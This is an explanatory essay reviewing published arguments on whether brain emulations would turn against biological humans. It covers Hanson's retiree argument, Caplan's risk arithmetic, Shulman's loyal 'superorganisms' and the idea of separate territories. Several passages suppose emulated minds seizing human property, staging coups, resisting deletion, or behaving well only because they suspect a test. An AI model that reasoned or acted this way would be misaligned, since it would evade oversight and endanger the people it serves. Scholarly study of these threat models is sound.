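# Would Emulated Minds Side with Their Own Kind Against Biological Humans?

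## Brain emulations and the motives they would inherit

A brain emulation is software that reproduces the working of a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. To make one, technicians would scan a brain down to the connections between its nerve cells, build a computer model from the scan, and run the model in a robot or virtual body. Writers also call this "whole brain emulation" or "mind uploading", and call the resulting persons "uploads" or "ems". Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have argued for years about how such persons would live and what they would want, since an emulation would start with a human being's wants. Part of that argument concerns loyalty: whether emulations would come to see themselves as a group apart from biological humans (people who have not been emulated and live in ordinary bodies), and how a conflict between the two might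 go.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves "emulation" for a model that produces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes as the brain itself, at some chosen level of biological detail. It calls a model that matches the outputs by other means a simulation. Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which could copy the writer's style and opinions but would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary. An emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. This difference matters for motives because an accurate emulation would also run whatever process makes a person envious or loyal, and that process would go on producing envy and loyalty in situations that no diary covers.

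Human emulation is still a long way off. Zanichelli and colleagues found that no laboratory had individually recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once, and that the largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses (the junctions between neurons) was about one cubic millimeter, roughly a millionth of the whole. Work on the fruit fly, which has some 140,000 neurons, is much further along. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems claimed a full fly-brain emulation driving a virtual body, though according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* it had not released the part that connected the brain to the body. In September Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*, presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, and hobbyists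 soon had "flies" playing video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, replied that nobody had uploaded a fly, because a wiring map omits the exact strength and delay of each synapse and most of the demonstrations he could check did not simulate the whole path from sensation to movement. At human scale, a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons in 2024, at 1/120th of natural speed and with largely guessed wiring. Max Schons describes that work in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* and expects a human emulation within the next few decades. The newest large project, a Stanford plan to build a digital twin of the human brain from five years of data still to be collected, drew questions about its usefulness and feasibility in The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026).

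### What changes when a mind runs on a computer

An emulation could run faster than a brain. Its speed-up is how many times faster it runs, and subjective time is time as the emulation experiences it. At a speed-up of 1,000, an emulation would experience 1,000 subjective years in one calendar year. If a biological human took one minute to answer a question, the emulation would wait nearly 17 subjective hours.

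Operators could also copy an emulation. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, point out that an emulation would take vastly more computing to develop than to run, so whoever owned the first good one would have reason to sell its labor many times over. The emulations copied from one person may be called a copy clan. Its members would all remember the same childhood, but their lives would diverge after copying.

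Backups would make accidents less of a threat, since an emulation with a copy saved the night before would lose only a day of memories and carry on. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* notes that emulations would not age physically, and raises the worry that undying minds could lock a society's values in place for a very long time. Long-lived emulations running much faster than humans would also quickly diverge from them in experience, since a subjective century takes about five weeks at 1,000 times human speed. Dearnaley (2023), in *3. Uploading*, adds that similar copies might merge again, and that emulations could communicate at a much higher bandwidth than biological humans can.

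Emulations would run on machines that somebody has to own, power and cool. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) estimates that a single emulation running on current hardware would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 data-center chips, mostly to hold the state of its synapses in memory, at a cost of $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Whoever controls the machines can slow an emulation down or stop it. A reader who replied to Dearnaley's essay thought this solved the problem of unruly emulations, because their hosts could power them down or copy them less often. Emulations would see that power over them as a constant threat.

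### Hanson's scenario and its rivals

Most of the debate uses a scenario from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, who developed it in his book *The Age of Em* and summarized it in *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy. Hanson supposes that emulations are the first cheap form of human-level AI. Traditional machines differ so much from people that people and machines each keep the jobs they do better. Emulations would be similar enough to people to replace them almost anywhere, and if they did some jobs much better, they would probably do most jobs better. Employers would copy the best workers, so most emulations would descend from a few hundred people. The number of emulations would grow very fast, and wages would fall until they barely covered the cost of running an emulation.

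Biological humans would all have to retire quickly. As a group they would still be rich, and would get richer fast, because they would own much of what the new economy used. They would become rentiers, living on income from property rather than labor. The emulations would crowd into a few dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to biological humans, at least for a while. The emulations would run at widely varying speeds, typically about 1,000 times human speed. Many would be short-lived copies made for a task of a few hours, and would then end or retire. Those that continued would work for perhaps a subjective century and then retire to a slower speed.

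Hanson thinks the whole era might last only a year or two before something else replaced it. That is less reassuring for biological property owners than it sounds, because emulated workers running at the typical speed would experience 1,000 or 2,000 subjective years, enough for ten or twenty full careers end to end. They would have a history of their own about as long as the one that separates a modern reader from the Middle Ages or the Roman Empire.

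Hanson considers this scenario likely but says he is not advocating it. Its assumption about speed is among the easiest to attack. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts the limit at about five times human speed on current hardware. A detailed brain model has to update every neuron once per 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and all the chips must finish one step before any can begin the next. At five times human speed, the chips have 20 microseconds for each step, and the neuron calculations take about 11 of those. At ten times, they have only 10 microseconds, which is too short for the neuron calculations alone. At Hanson's 1,000 times, they would have a tenth of a microsecond, far less than a single message needs to cross the network. The paper also estimates that all the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations, each costing 40 to 200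 times as much per hour of work as the person it came from. If so, emulations would be rare and expensive, and purpose-built AI would do the work that Hanson assigns to emulations.

The two estimates conflict less than they appear to, because the lower one concerns the first emulations on chips of the 2020s, while Hanson was writing about a technology he expected sometime in the next century. More efficient ways of running a brain model may also be found. Still, any argument based on the figure of 1,000 depends on hardware that does not exist.

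The scenarios also differ in who gets emulated. Bradley and Saad imagine an emulation named Emma, built in 2080 from scans of thousands of volunteers, so she has no single earlier life to remember. Dearnaley considers private individuals who upload themselves, some to escape death, and who may leave living relatives behind. An uploaded grandmother with grandchildren in ordinary bodies has a reason to care about biological humans that Emma lacks. A worker copied from one of the few hundred people in Hanson's scenario may once have had such a reason, but several subjective centuries ago.

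### Three inherited motives

Three motives matter most for the question of loyalty. Self-preservation is the wish to go on existing and the readiness to act on that wish. Status seeking is the pursuit of rank, respect and admiration. In-group favoritism is treating the people one counts as "us" (the in-group) better than the people one counts as "them" (the out-group). It requires no ill will; a mother shows it when she pays for piano lessons for her own daughter and no other child. Out-group hostility is a willingness to harm another group even when doing so leaves one worse off, and a person can have strong in-group favoritism with very little of this hostility.

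These motives would operate under unfamiliar conditions in an emulation. Backups might soften the fear of sudden death, but an emulation that wanted to survive would then worry about its machines and who controlled them. Status depends on an audience, and the only audience able to keep up a conversation with an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would be other fast emulations. Favoritism toward one's own group does not determine which group that is. An emulation could go on favoring the original person's family and country, or come to favor its copy clan, its employer, or emulations in general.

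Emulation might also alter these motives. 80,000 Hours doubts that human motives would necessarily survive in such a strange environment. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* raises a more technical worry about the rules by which synapses change over hours and days, which neuroscientists understand far less well than how neurons fire. Drugs, sleep loss and small genetic differences all affect these changes and alter mood, memory and personality. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might be recognizable as the original person but learn and feel differently, as if after long use of a drug. Such an error could weaken the person's conscience as easily as their desire for status.

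### Having human desires and serving other people's good

Dearnaley argues that even a perfect copy of a decent person would give biological humans little security. His essay is part of a series on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals fit the good of the people it affects, and it argues that a human mind is not automatically aligned just because it already has human values. Having human desires, as Stalin did, is different from being devoted to fulfilling other people's, which is unusual enough among humans to have its own name, love. A fully aligned agent in Dearnaley's sense would have no self-interested desires and would preserve itself only to go on helping. He thinks that even very good parents fall short of that standard with their own children.

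Most people have a conscience and a sense of fairness, but they also want power, security, savings, the admiration of their near-peers, and good things for their relatives. An exact emulation would inherit all of these motives. For example, a conscientious engineer might pay her taxes, give to charity and never steal, but spend most of her income on her own household. If electricity ran short, her emulation might have to choose between slowing down the machines that she and her friends live on and cutting the supply to a distant town of biological humans. She could vote to cut the town's supply without any malice, because she would be favoring the people closest to her, as she always had, and those people would now be emulations.

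Dearnaley sets a very high standard of selflessness, but people can usually live in peace without meeting it, as neighbors do for decades. He replies that law and the police keep those neighbors civil. These work on people of ordinary abilities, but would no longer restrain emulations that could think faster, multiply and improve themselves. He would forbid or closely supervise such advantages and have a well-aligned, more capable AI enforce the rules. His historical evidence is weaker than this reasoning because it comes mostly from autocrats, who he admits may be a biased sample of humanity.

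Dearnaley expects emulations to compete with one another as much as with anyone else, and thinks that most of them would be among the losers if things went badly, so his argument doesn't predict a simple split between emulations and biological humans. He also mentions that a powerful upload would want food, palaces and servants for relatives who were still biological. This inherited favoritism could keep emulations tied to biological humans for as long as their old attachments lasted. For emulations to side with their own kind, something would first have to make them see other emulations as the group that mattered.

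Mistreatment could give emulations a motive to side against biological humans. Dearnaley expects emulations to resent slavery or second-class citizenship just as any human would, and he proposes giving them rights, with each original person keeping one vote that any copies must share. This rule would stop people from winning elections by duplicating themselves. In Hanson's world, though, the emulations descended from a few hundred people would share a few hundred votes, while the retired humans whose economy they ran would have billions.

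Some people in AI safety are drawn to brain emulation by the hope that an emulation could be safer than an AI designed from scratch. They reason that its motives would be human, and that people have long experience of understanding one another. 80,000 Hours sets out this case but adds that humans can be untrustworthy, selfish and cruel. Schons took up the subject largely because of this hope, but now says he is less certain of it, given how fast AI is developing.

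### Why the evidence is indirect

Nobody has emulated a human being, so nobody can observe whom an emulation would favor. The evidence has to come from things that resemble emulations in some respect. Theorists have published arguments and formal models of what assumptions such as Hanson's would imply about loyalty among copies and conflict over computing hardware. Psychologists have run experiments on favoritism between groups and on how something's speed affects whether people think it has a mind. Researchers have also tested language models, which learned from human writing, for the same favoritism. Field experiments bear on whether contact between groups reduces hostility, and surveys cover who would choose to upload and how other people would receive them. The evidence on changes that take generations is historical. It covers emigrants' ties to kin and homeland, minorities whose trade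 made them useful to a majority that could also rob them, and settler colonies that broke with their founding states. The people in these studies and histories could not copy themselves, and they all lived at the same speed as their rivals.

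## Published arguments about whether emulations would turn on humans

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) asks what would stop emulations from taking over by force. In its scenario, new emulations borrow the price of their computers and bodies and repay the loans from their wages. The repayments go to investors, many of them biological humans whose wages have collapsed. Hanson thought this arrangement could leave nearly everyone better off, provided that people had spread their savings widely enough to own part of the lending firms. The arrangement would also let emulations ruin a great many humans without violence, by refusing to repay their loans.

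He answered by asking why short people don't kill all the tall people. Every society contains groups that could seize power if their members acted together, but such revolts are rare. Short people know that if they killed the tall, blonds might be killed next, and many short people are blond. They also live among tall people and have tall friends.

Hanson argued that violence is more common between groups that live apart, as when neighboring nations go to war, ethnic minorities revolt against governments run by another ethnicity, or slaves and other segregated classes rebel. He therefore advised letting emulations live and work with ordinary people, and borrow and trade through the same institutions. He thought that banishing them to space or the sea might be a mistake, and that treating them as property or taxing them especially heavily would be a worse one. If voters insisted on compensating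 people who lost their wages, he accepted some taxation as better than a ban, though he noted that such a tax would take from poor emulations to pay relatively rich humans.

Comparing the divide between emulations and biological humans to height understates it. Height varies by degrees, tall and short people turn up in the same family, and short people don't have their own institutions, such as banks. The line between emulations and humans would be much sharper. Hanson's own 1994 description of emulation life also makes friendship across that line difficult. Some of his emulations have bodies 7 millimeters tall and live by the billion in a single high-rise, under an artificial sun that rises and sets about 260 times a day to match their speed. For one of them, an hour's lunch with a human friend would take nearly 11 subjective days. Their speed would separate them from humans even if no government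 segregated them. Slower emulations could keep up friendships with humans, but they would fall behind their faster colleagues.

A stronger argument is that emulations would spare humans for fear of being attacked next. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects emulations to divide by speed, city, age, wealth and clan size, so an emulation in a small clan would have its own reasons to dislike a rule that the strong may rob the weak. But this fear protects humans only if emulations see an attack on humans as a precedent for attacks on one another. If they all agreed that humans were a special case, small clans could join the attack and still feel safe.

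### Humans as retirees

By 2016 Hanson was comparing the humans who live off investments in his scenario to today's retirees. Workers could overpower retirees and take their savings, but they almost never do. Hanson's explanation, which the economist Bryan Caplan quotes at length in his Econlib review (2016), is that robbing retirees would destabilize the legal, financial and political order that workers rely on, and that workers have many personal ties to retirees. Hanson acknowledged that workers today expect to grow old and retire, while no emulation expects to become a biological human. But emulations would retire too, and a slow emulation living on its savings would be vulnerable in much the same way as a human.

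Scott Alexander writes in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* that rich emulations would oppose confiscating human property for fear of losing their own next. He adds that retired emulations might gain political power out of proportion to their numbers, as older Americans have, and use it to protect slow, rich people in general.

Hanson's hope depends on emulations sharing the humans' institutions, or using closely connected ones, and keeping many direct social ties to humans. The first condition is easier to meet, but it protects humans only if the two groups' finances are too entangled to separate. If a register listed every shareholder as biological or emulated, a court could cancel the biological holdings and leave the rest alone. But if both groups' savings sat in the same pension funds, and those funds had lent to one another, nobody could take the humans' savings without hurting many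 retired emulations.

The second condition looks weaker. In Hanson's summary of his chapter on humans, emulations feel gratitude toward humans but no respect. He also expects the human share of total wealth to fall even as humans get richer in absolute terms, which would make robbing them less and less worthwhile. If humans owned 90% of everything at the start, taking it all would multiply the emulations' wealth by ten. If humans later owned 1%, taking it would add only about 1%. The temptation would be greatest early, when many emulations would still have living human friends and relatives.

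### Caplan's case for a massacre

Caplan, a university colleague of Hanson's, objected on Econlib to Hanson calling humans "marginalized" when they would own most of the world's wealth. He argued that emulations would not dominate the humans they worked for, just as workers don't dominate shareholders. In the comments, Hanson replied to a similar point by asking how much control stockholders really have over public firms. That is a good answer, and it weakens both men's reassurances, because an owner who cannot control a firm in ordinary times has little chance of controlling it during a revolt.

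Caplan's other criticism was that humans would like the world as Hanson describes it, but that its logic leads to their destruction. In his short summary on Bet On It, *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he argued that emulations would develop a "radically separate identity and social network" within a few of their own generations. They would vastly outnumber the humans, who would be "true rentiers", holding most of the wealth and contributing nothing to the economy. He thought the resulting conflict could plausibly be genocidal.

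The claim about identity compares emulations to human generations, and the comparison fits badly. The grandchildren of emigrants grow up without seeing the old country, but emulations in Hanson's world mostly start as adults, and a new copy made from an old scan would remember a human childhood as clearly as the first copy did. A reader of Caplan's review raised a different objection, that owners could copy and delete emulations so easily that no separate culture would ever form. This is plausible for copies that exist for an afternoon, but less so for those that work for a subjective century, mostly with one another, and might go years without speaking to a human. Those emulations could stop thinking of humans as their people even though they remember being human.

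The rentier argument is hard to judge on its own because some rentier classes have lasted for centuries and others have lost everything in a few years. Numbers would matter a good deal in an election, but in a fight they might matter less than control of the power supply.

Caplan did not expect the massacre. He thought employers would copy the most robot-like people they could find, humble workaholics with little personal life, and that biological humans would stay in charge of them indefinitely. His warning applies to emulations psychologically like ordinary people, which Hanson assumes throughout his book. Hanson answered in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em* that emulations could be more submissive than today's workers and still be recognizably human. He pointed out that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between 1820 and 1850, and that historians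 have no trouble understanding them. The two men also argued over whether owners would enslave emulations, a dispute Hanson summarized in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*.

Docility would protect humans less than Caplan supposed. Docile workers obey whoever gives the orders, and in Hanson's scenario many of the managers would also be emulations. If those managers decided to seize human property, docile workers would carry out the plan. Humans would be safe only if the managers were docile too, but Hanson expects emulations to be about as elite as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic champions, who are rarely described as humble.

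### How large is the risk?

Caplan argued in Econlib that because emulations would live through millennia in a single human year, even a 0.5% chance per generation that they expropriate humanity would add up to a chance of about 40% per year. Hanson replied that Caplan had read too much reassurance into the retiree passage. He said that "a reasonable hope" is different from "don't worry", and that he could offer few guarantees, especially about what might follow the emulation era. In *The Age of Em* on Bet On It, Caplan set the question of guarantees aside and asked whether his argument was wrong and, if so, why.

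The arithmetic is correct for about 100 generations. If each generation has a 0.5% chance of expropriating humans, the chance that none of 100 generations does so is 0.995^100, or about 61%, which leaves about a 39% chance that at least one does. For a risk *p* in each of *n* generations, the total risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

However, 100 generations of 25 years take 2,500 subjective years. At the typical speed-up of 1,000, a calendar year contains only 40 generations, so the total falls to 18%. The meaning of "generation" is also unclear for people who begin as adults and rarely have children. If it means a full career lasting a subjective century, a calendar year contains ten generations and the total is about 5%.

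The calculation also assumes that each generation's risk is independent of the others. Suppose instead that nobody knows whether emulations are dangerous. There is a 10% chance that every generation has a 5% risk of turning on humans, and a 90% chance that no generation ever will. The average risk for any one generation, judged in advance, is still 0.5%, but the total risk can never rise above 10%, however many generations go by.

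| Risk in each generation | Generations in the year | Chance of expropriation within the year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, independent | 100 | 39% |
| 0.5%, independent | 40 | 18% |
| 0.5%, independent | 10 | 5% |
| 10% chance that it is always 5%, otherwise always zero | 100 | 10% |
| 10% chance that it is always 5%, otherwise always zero | 40 | 9% |
| Starts at 0.5% and rises by 0.1 percentage points each generation | 40 | 63% |

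If the risks are independent and known to be 0.5% per generation, humans learn nothing about the next generation from 40 peaceful ones. If the danger is either permanent or absent, 40 peaceful generations lower the chance that it exists from 10% to about 1.4%. Whenever a risk is constant over time but its size is uncertain, the total risk is lower than Caplan's method gives.

Which version is closer to the truth depends on what would cause a revolt. A financial crash or an unusually persuasive leader could occur in any generation, so the risks from such causes are nearly independent. Shared pension funds or a standing grievance over slavery would last through many generations and make their risks rise or fall together. Caplan, however, expected the risk to grow as emulations drifted away from humans. In the last row of the table, a risk that starts at his 0.5% and climbs to 4.4% by the fortieth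 generation gives a total of 63%. The shrinking human share of wealth would instead lower the risk over time.

All these totals start from a number Caplan chose to show how a small risk adds up, and no data support it or any alternative. The totals also depend heavily on speed. At five times human speed, the limit one estimate gives for current hardware, a 25-year generation would last five calendar years. A person who lived to 80 would see 16 generations, and an independent 0.5% risk in each would come to about 8% over that lifetime. Caplan's argument shows that a high speed-up can turn a small risk into a serious one for people living at ordinary speed, but not that humans would probably be dead within the year. Even 5% a year would be alarming for people who had no other income and could not go back to work.

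### Emulations that mean well

The kind of conflict Caplan describes requires some ill will, or at least greed, but emulations might also push biological humans aside while wishing them no harm. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2021) call minds "super-beneficiaries" if they could get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. Emulations might qualify simply because they would need fewer resources. They would need no farmland, and a virtual mansion would take few more resources than a virtual shed.

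In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes 2007), an email exchange with the bioethicist James Hughes, Hanson suggested that without regulation, an emulation might earn $1 a year. At that wage, the $30,000 a retired human spends in a year would keep 30,000 emulations running. Health services already refuse some treatments because the same money would do more good for other patients. An emulated official who reasoned the same way might cut the budget for human hospitals a little each year, or offer their patients only free uploading. The official could do this with ordinary human values, and might sincerely regret it.

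Two biological humans have already questioned how much help is owed to people who refuse to become emulations. Hanson leaned toward giving much less weight to such people's higher living costs, since emulations would be cheaper to help. Hughes compared them to someone who turns down a treatment for a disability and then asks for special accommodation, and he called their case weak. But he worried that this reasoning made everyone who stayed in a body look undeserving, and he wanted a better way to describe how the two kinds of people might live together. Hanson replied that he did not know whether there was one.

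The argument fails while emulations are expensive. If one costs at least $20,000 an hour to run, as on current hardware, a biological human costs less to support, and an efficient official would shut down the emulation. The argument gains force only if hardware becomes extremely cheap. By then the emulations' economy would probably be much larger, so supporting humans might cost almost nothing, which is the best reason to expect good treatment. Hanson's scenario has the economy doubling about once a month. After 12 doublings it would be 4,096 times its original size, and a welfare bill that took a tenth of all output at the start would take about 0.002%. Supporting humans would stay this cheap only as long as the economy could grow without using the land, water and energy that humans need.

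Emulations might also support humans because they would inherit human values. People spend a good deal on grandparents who may no longer be productive, and on rare animals that were never productive. People also respect established arrangements out of habit, which is why several rich democracies still have monarchs. Emulations might also feel grateful to the species that made them. Most of these feelings are strong enough to justify a small expense, but people who love rare animals still build roads through their habitats. It is less clear that the feelings would hold if supporting humans meant giving up something emulations badly wanted, such as room for their own copies.

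### Living together or apart

Some writers would deal with the danger by giving each group its own territory. During the 2006 debate between Hanson and Hughes, Russell Wallace proposed that an AI in control of the world should set up regions that could not interfere with one another, including one for emulations and one for unmodified humans. Hughes objected that outsiders sometimes have good reason to enter a country, such as when its rulers are violating human rights. He also asked who would control the AI. An AI strong enough to keep the regions apart would amount to a monarch unless people could replace it, and if they could, it would be part of a world government.

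A version without the supervising AI would leave Earth to biological humans and give emulations the rest of the reachable universe. Members of each group could visit, trade and work in the other's territory, but could vote only in their own. The main advantage is that emulations could not outvote humans on Earth by copying themselves. However, the border would hold only as long as the emulations respected it. Powerful countries usually leave weak neighbors alone, but emulations might not if they came to think humans were wasting a whole planet.

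In 1994, by contrast, Hanson warned against sending emulations into space, and neighboring nations were the first example on his list of groups that fight. He still held this view in 2016, when he recommended, among other things, mixing human and emulation institutions. Travel time is also a practical difficulty. A seven-month voyage to Mars would last more than 580 subjective years for an emulation that stayed awake at 1,000 times human speed. Emulations could pause themselves for the trip, or travel as data once there were computers at the other end, but their homes and customers would be on Earth. Hanson expects their speed to discourage space travel. The border between emulations and humans would therefore probably run around a few data centers on Earth for a long time, with the humans' power stations on the human side.

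The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because humans and emulations could share an economy without sharing a parliament. Hanson's retiree argument depends on common courts, contracts and pension funds, which people in separate countries can have. Separate voting would keep humans from losing every election, and joint ownership would give emulations a reason to respect human property. Hughes suggested a different compromise, a legislature with one chamber representing personalities and another representing bodies. A clan of a million copies would count once in the first chamber and a million times in the second, so humans would have a veto if they still outnumbered the clans.

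None of these schemes would create the kind of friendships that hold short and tall people together, because very fast emulations would have few human friends under any constitution. The case for integration is therefore strongest for emulations that run near human speed, which are also the most likely to live and work among humans without any policy to encourage it. A government could still affect whether emulations had a grievance, since those that were banished would have more reason for one than those that chose to live apart.

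### The earlier dispute about posthumans

Bioethicists had a similar argument about people with altered genes. George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi (2002), in *Protecting the Endangered Human*, predicted that a new "posthuman" species would probably look down on ordinary humans and treat them as fit for slaughter or slavery. They called for an international treaty to make heritable genetic changes a crime against humanity. IEET's *Humanism for personhood*, which attacks their position, quotes their view that belonging to the human species is "central to the meaning and enforcement of human rights".

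Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, replied that humans and posthumans could both have dignity, and that respecting one did not require denying the other. In a passage that a critic quotes in First Things' *Transhumanists and “Human Dignity”*, he bases dignity on what someone is and could become, not on pedigree or origin. The critic took him to mean that nobody need fear posthumans as long as everyone agrees on their equal dignity. But a principle of equal dignity protects the weaker group only if the stronger group accepts it, and Annas and his colleagues predicted that the stronger group would not.

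But their own principle would be dangerous in a world with emulations. An emulation has no genome and belongs to no biological species, so if rights depended on membership in the human species, emulations would have no rights. That would give them the kind of grievance that Hanson thought made slaves rebel. If emulations later came to power and kept the principle, but replaced the human species with their own kind, biological humans would have no rights.

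The prediction of slaughter also applies poorly to emulations. Genetic engineers might produce people with unfamiliar minds who had never been ordinary humans, whereas an accurate emulation would have an ordinary human mind. Most emulations in Hanson's scenario would also remember growing up in a body. Someone who believes she is the same person she was before her brain was scanned can hardly think people with bodies are worthless, because that would include her younger self. Genetic enhancement is better for peace in one way, because it could come in many degrees and a single family might include several of them. Uploading is one large step, and even an emulation who remembered having a body could feel that she had left that life behind.

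## Models of loyalty among copies of one person

An emulation that had left her old life behind might still feel no loyalty to emulations in general. She might care most about her own copies and see other people's copies as competitors for work. In Hanson's summary of *The Age of Em*, emulations trust their copy clans more than people today trust their families or identical twins. About 1,000 clans earn most of the wages, and their members discriminate against rarer clans. Day to day, however, most emulations take their clan for granted and identify more with a job and a team. Employers often copy whole teams together, and the members of many teams socialize mostly with each other.

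An emulation could be loyal to a team, a clan, all emulations or humanity. Evolutionary theory offers some guidance about which of these loyalties would spread, and studies of twins give a rough idea of how people would feel about their copies.

### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection favors helping a relative. Tornero, Sánchez-Romera and colleagues (2017), in *Altruistic Behavior among Twins*, state his rule as *C* < *rB*, where *C* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *B* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness, the share of genes they have in common by descent. For full siblings, *r* is one half, so if a woman has one fewer child because she helps her sister, selection favors the help only if the sister gains more than two. For identical twins, *r* is 1, so a gain of more than one child is enough.

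Emulations would pass on no genes, but copying would pass on all of a person's dispositions, including learned ones. Two fresh copies have a relatedness (*r*) of 1, and their gains and losses can be counted in further copies. Suppose a tired copy could earn enough on its hardware to pay for 10 more copies, and a rested copy could earn enough for 12. If the tired copy gives its place to the rested one, it loses 10 and the rested copy gains 12, so selection favors giving way. For an emulation of the person's sister, the gain would have to be more than 20 to justify the same sacrifice. For a stranger, *r* is about zero, and no gain would be large enough unless the stranger repaid the favor.

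The rule describes which dispositions spread, but it would not motivate a newly made emulation. She would have the feelings of the person she was copied from, whose ancestors hardly ever met an exact copy of themselves. The tired worker might see giving up her place as dying and refuse. Most emulations would accept such a bargain only after clans that accepted it had outgrown clans that refused.

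A new copy might resent the original. In 1994 Hanson imagined an emulated contract lawyer who agrees to be copied on the understanding that the original keeps her painting, her spouse and her job, while the copy starts from scratch. The copy would remember the wedding as well as the original does.

Selection for clan loyalty would also depend on competition between clans. If one clan held nearly every job, a member who helped another member get work would usually be taking it from a third member, so the clan as a whole would gain little.

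### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman (2010) argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would produce "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He noted that people work much better when rested and interested than when tired or bored. An operator could therefore save an emulation at its best moment, start a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy when the task was done. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that took less than an hour. Devotion to the group would lead copies to accept deletion rather than fear it and try to escape. It would also let the group try out training methods on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best pupils and delete the rest.

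Some people already hold views that would make deletion easier to accept. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, such as that of memory and character. In a survey Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought she dies. Someone who shares Parfit's view might consider being replaced by a copy saved last night no worse than forgetting a night of drinking.

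However, that survey question concerns a person's successors. A worker facing deletion would also have to care about copies that branched off earlier and shared none of her recent life. Shulman answered that even an emulation who cared only about her own successors would want them to care about one another. An emulation who makes two copies and values them equally is better off if neither would cheat the other, so she has reason to train both to be loyal.

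Operators could also check that loyalty in advance. They could put a saved copy through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, inspect its software, and then copy it to make any number of workers. Deleting each worker after a short time would prevent experience from changing its values. An emulation that suspected a test would behave well, however. In *The Age of Em*, emulations in unusual situations suspect that they are in a simulation, which makes them especially loyal. This could hamper a coup, because an officer ordered to seize the parliament might think her superiors were testing her.

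Competition would then spread the loyal clans. If wages barely covered the cost of hardware, a group with a modest advantage could outbid its rivals for machines. Suppose loyal clans start with 1% of the hardware and can afford 10% more copies than their rivals in each round of copying. They would have half the hardware after 49 rounds and 99% after 97, which is less than two years at one round a week. A government could ban the practice, but Shulman expected countries that allowed it to grow faster and perhaps to impose their ways on the others by force.

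He illustrated this with a war between two countries that have weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first destroys the other completely, but the retaliation kills 90% of the aggressor's inhabitants. If those inhabitants care about their own survival, attacking would be a disaster, because each faces a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could replace its dead from saved copies as it built new hardware with the spoils, so its members would see the losses as no worse than everyday deletion. Growing back from 10% takes a little over three doublings, or two to three months if the economy doubles every few weeks, as it does in Hanson's scenario.

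The example assumes that archives, power stations and chip factories would survive the loss of nine-tenths of a country's inhabitants, which is a lot to expect. It also ignores any biological humans in the aggressor's territory, whom nobody could restore. A superorganism that cared only about its own members might also leave these humans out of its plans.

Copies of one saved state could also staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force. If each of 100 human plotters has an independent 5% chance of informing the police, their plot has less than a 1% chance of staying secret. If the plotters are instead 100 fresh copies of one person, and there is a 5% chance that she is the sort who informs, the plot has a 95% chance of staying secret, because nearly all the copies would make the same choice. This uniformity would also be a weakness, because an argument that persuaded one copy would probably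 persuade the rest.

Shulman thought this ability could serve good ends, such as enforcing a liberal constitution, or be used to create a permanent totalitarian state. Two countries that distrust each other could use joint teams of inspectors, copied from both ruling groups, to enforce a treaty. Regularly resetting the inspectors to a saved state would stop them from carrying military secrets home.

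### Hanson's objections

Hanson replied in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, that evolution and human organizations have produced strong loyalty in small groups but much less in large ones. People in one team or firm share more aims than people in one nation. Even creatures with the same values can coordinate badly, and finding and correcting differences in values can take a lot of resources. He granted that emulations copied from one highly trained worker would find it easier to agree, and that organizations might become somewhat larger as a result, but he saw no reason to expect this to unify a whole civilization.

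He also thought that constantly restarting from one saved copy would slow innovation. If some copies learned to repair pumps and others to negotiate contracts, there might be no easy way to combine those skills in one mind. The clan would have to settle for a master copy that was fairly good at both but worse at each than a specialist. An army of copies would have the same trouble in a long war. Soldiers who fought for a month would learn the enemy's habits but might also turn against the war. Replacing them with fresh copies would remove the doubts but also the experience, except for what the soldiers had written down.

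Hanson expected property rights and contracts to achieve most of what Shulman wanted from loyalty. Before making a copy, an emulation could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer cover its expenses. Clans would need property law anyway to protect themselves from one another, and using it among their own members would cost little more.

This answer works for ordinary business, but courts would not enforce a contract to overthrow them. Shulman had listed political action among the areas where people can't rely on legal methods of coordination, and a clan that planned to seize human property would have to rely on loyalty. Hanson's objections therefore count more against superorganisms dominating the labor market than against a coup by one loyal clan.

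A reader of Hanson's post pointed out that it matters which values the copies share. A million copies who all put the individual first would have the same values and still fight over the last working machine. Shulman called his paper a very brief sketch, and the subject has not advanced much since. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, a talk on futures with many competing AIs, Millidge (2025) called the topic "still fairly underexplored" and mentioned Hanson's book as one of the few treatments.

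### How copying would select values

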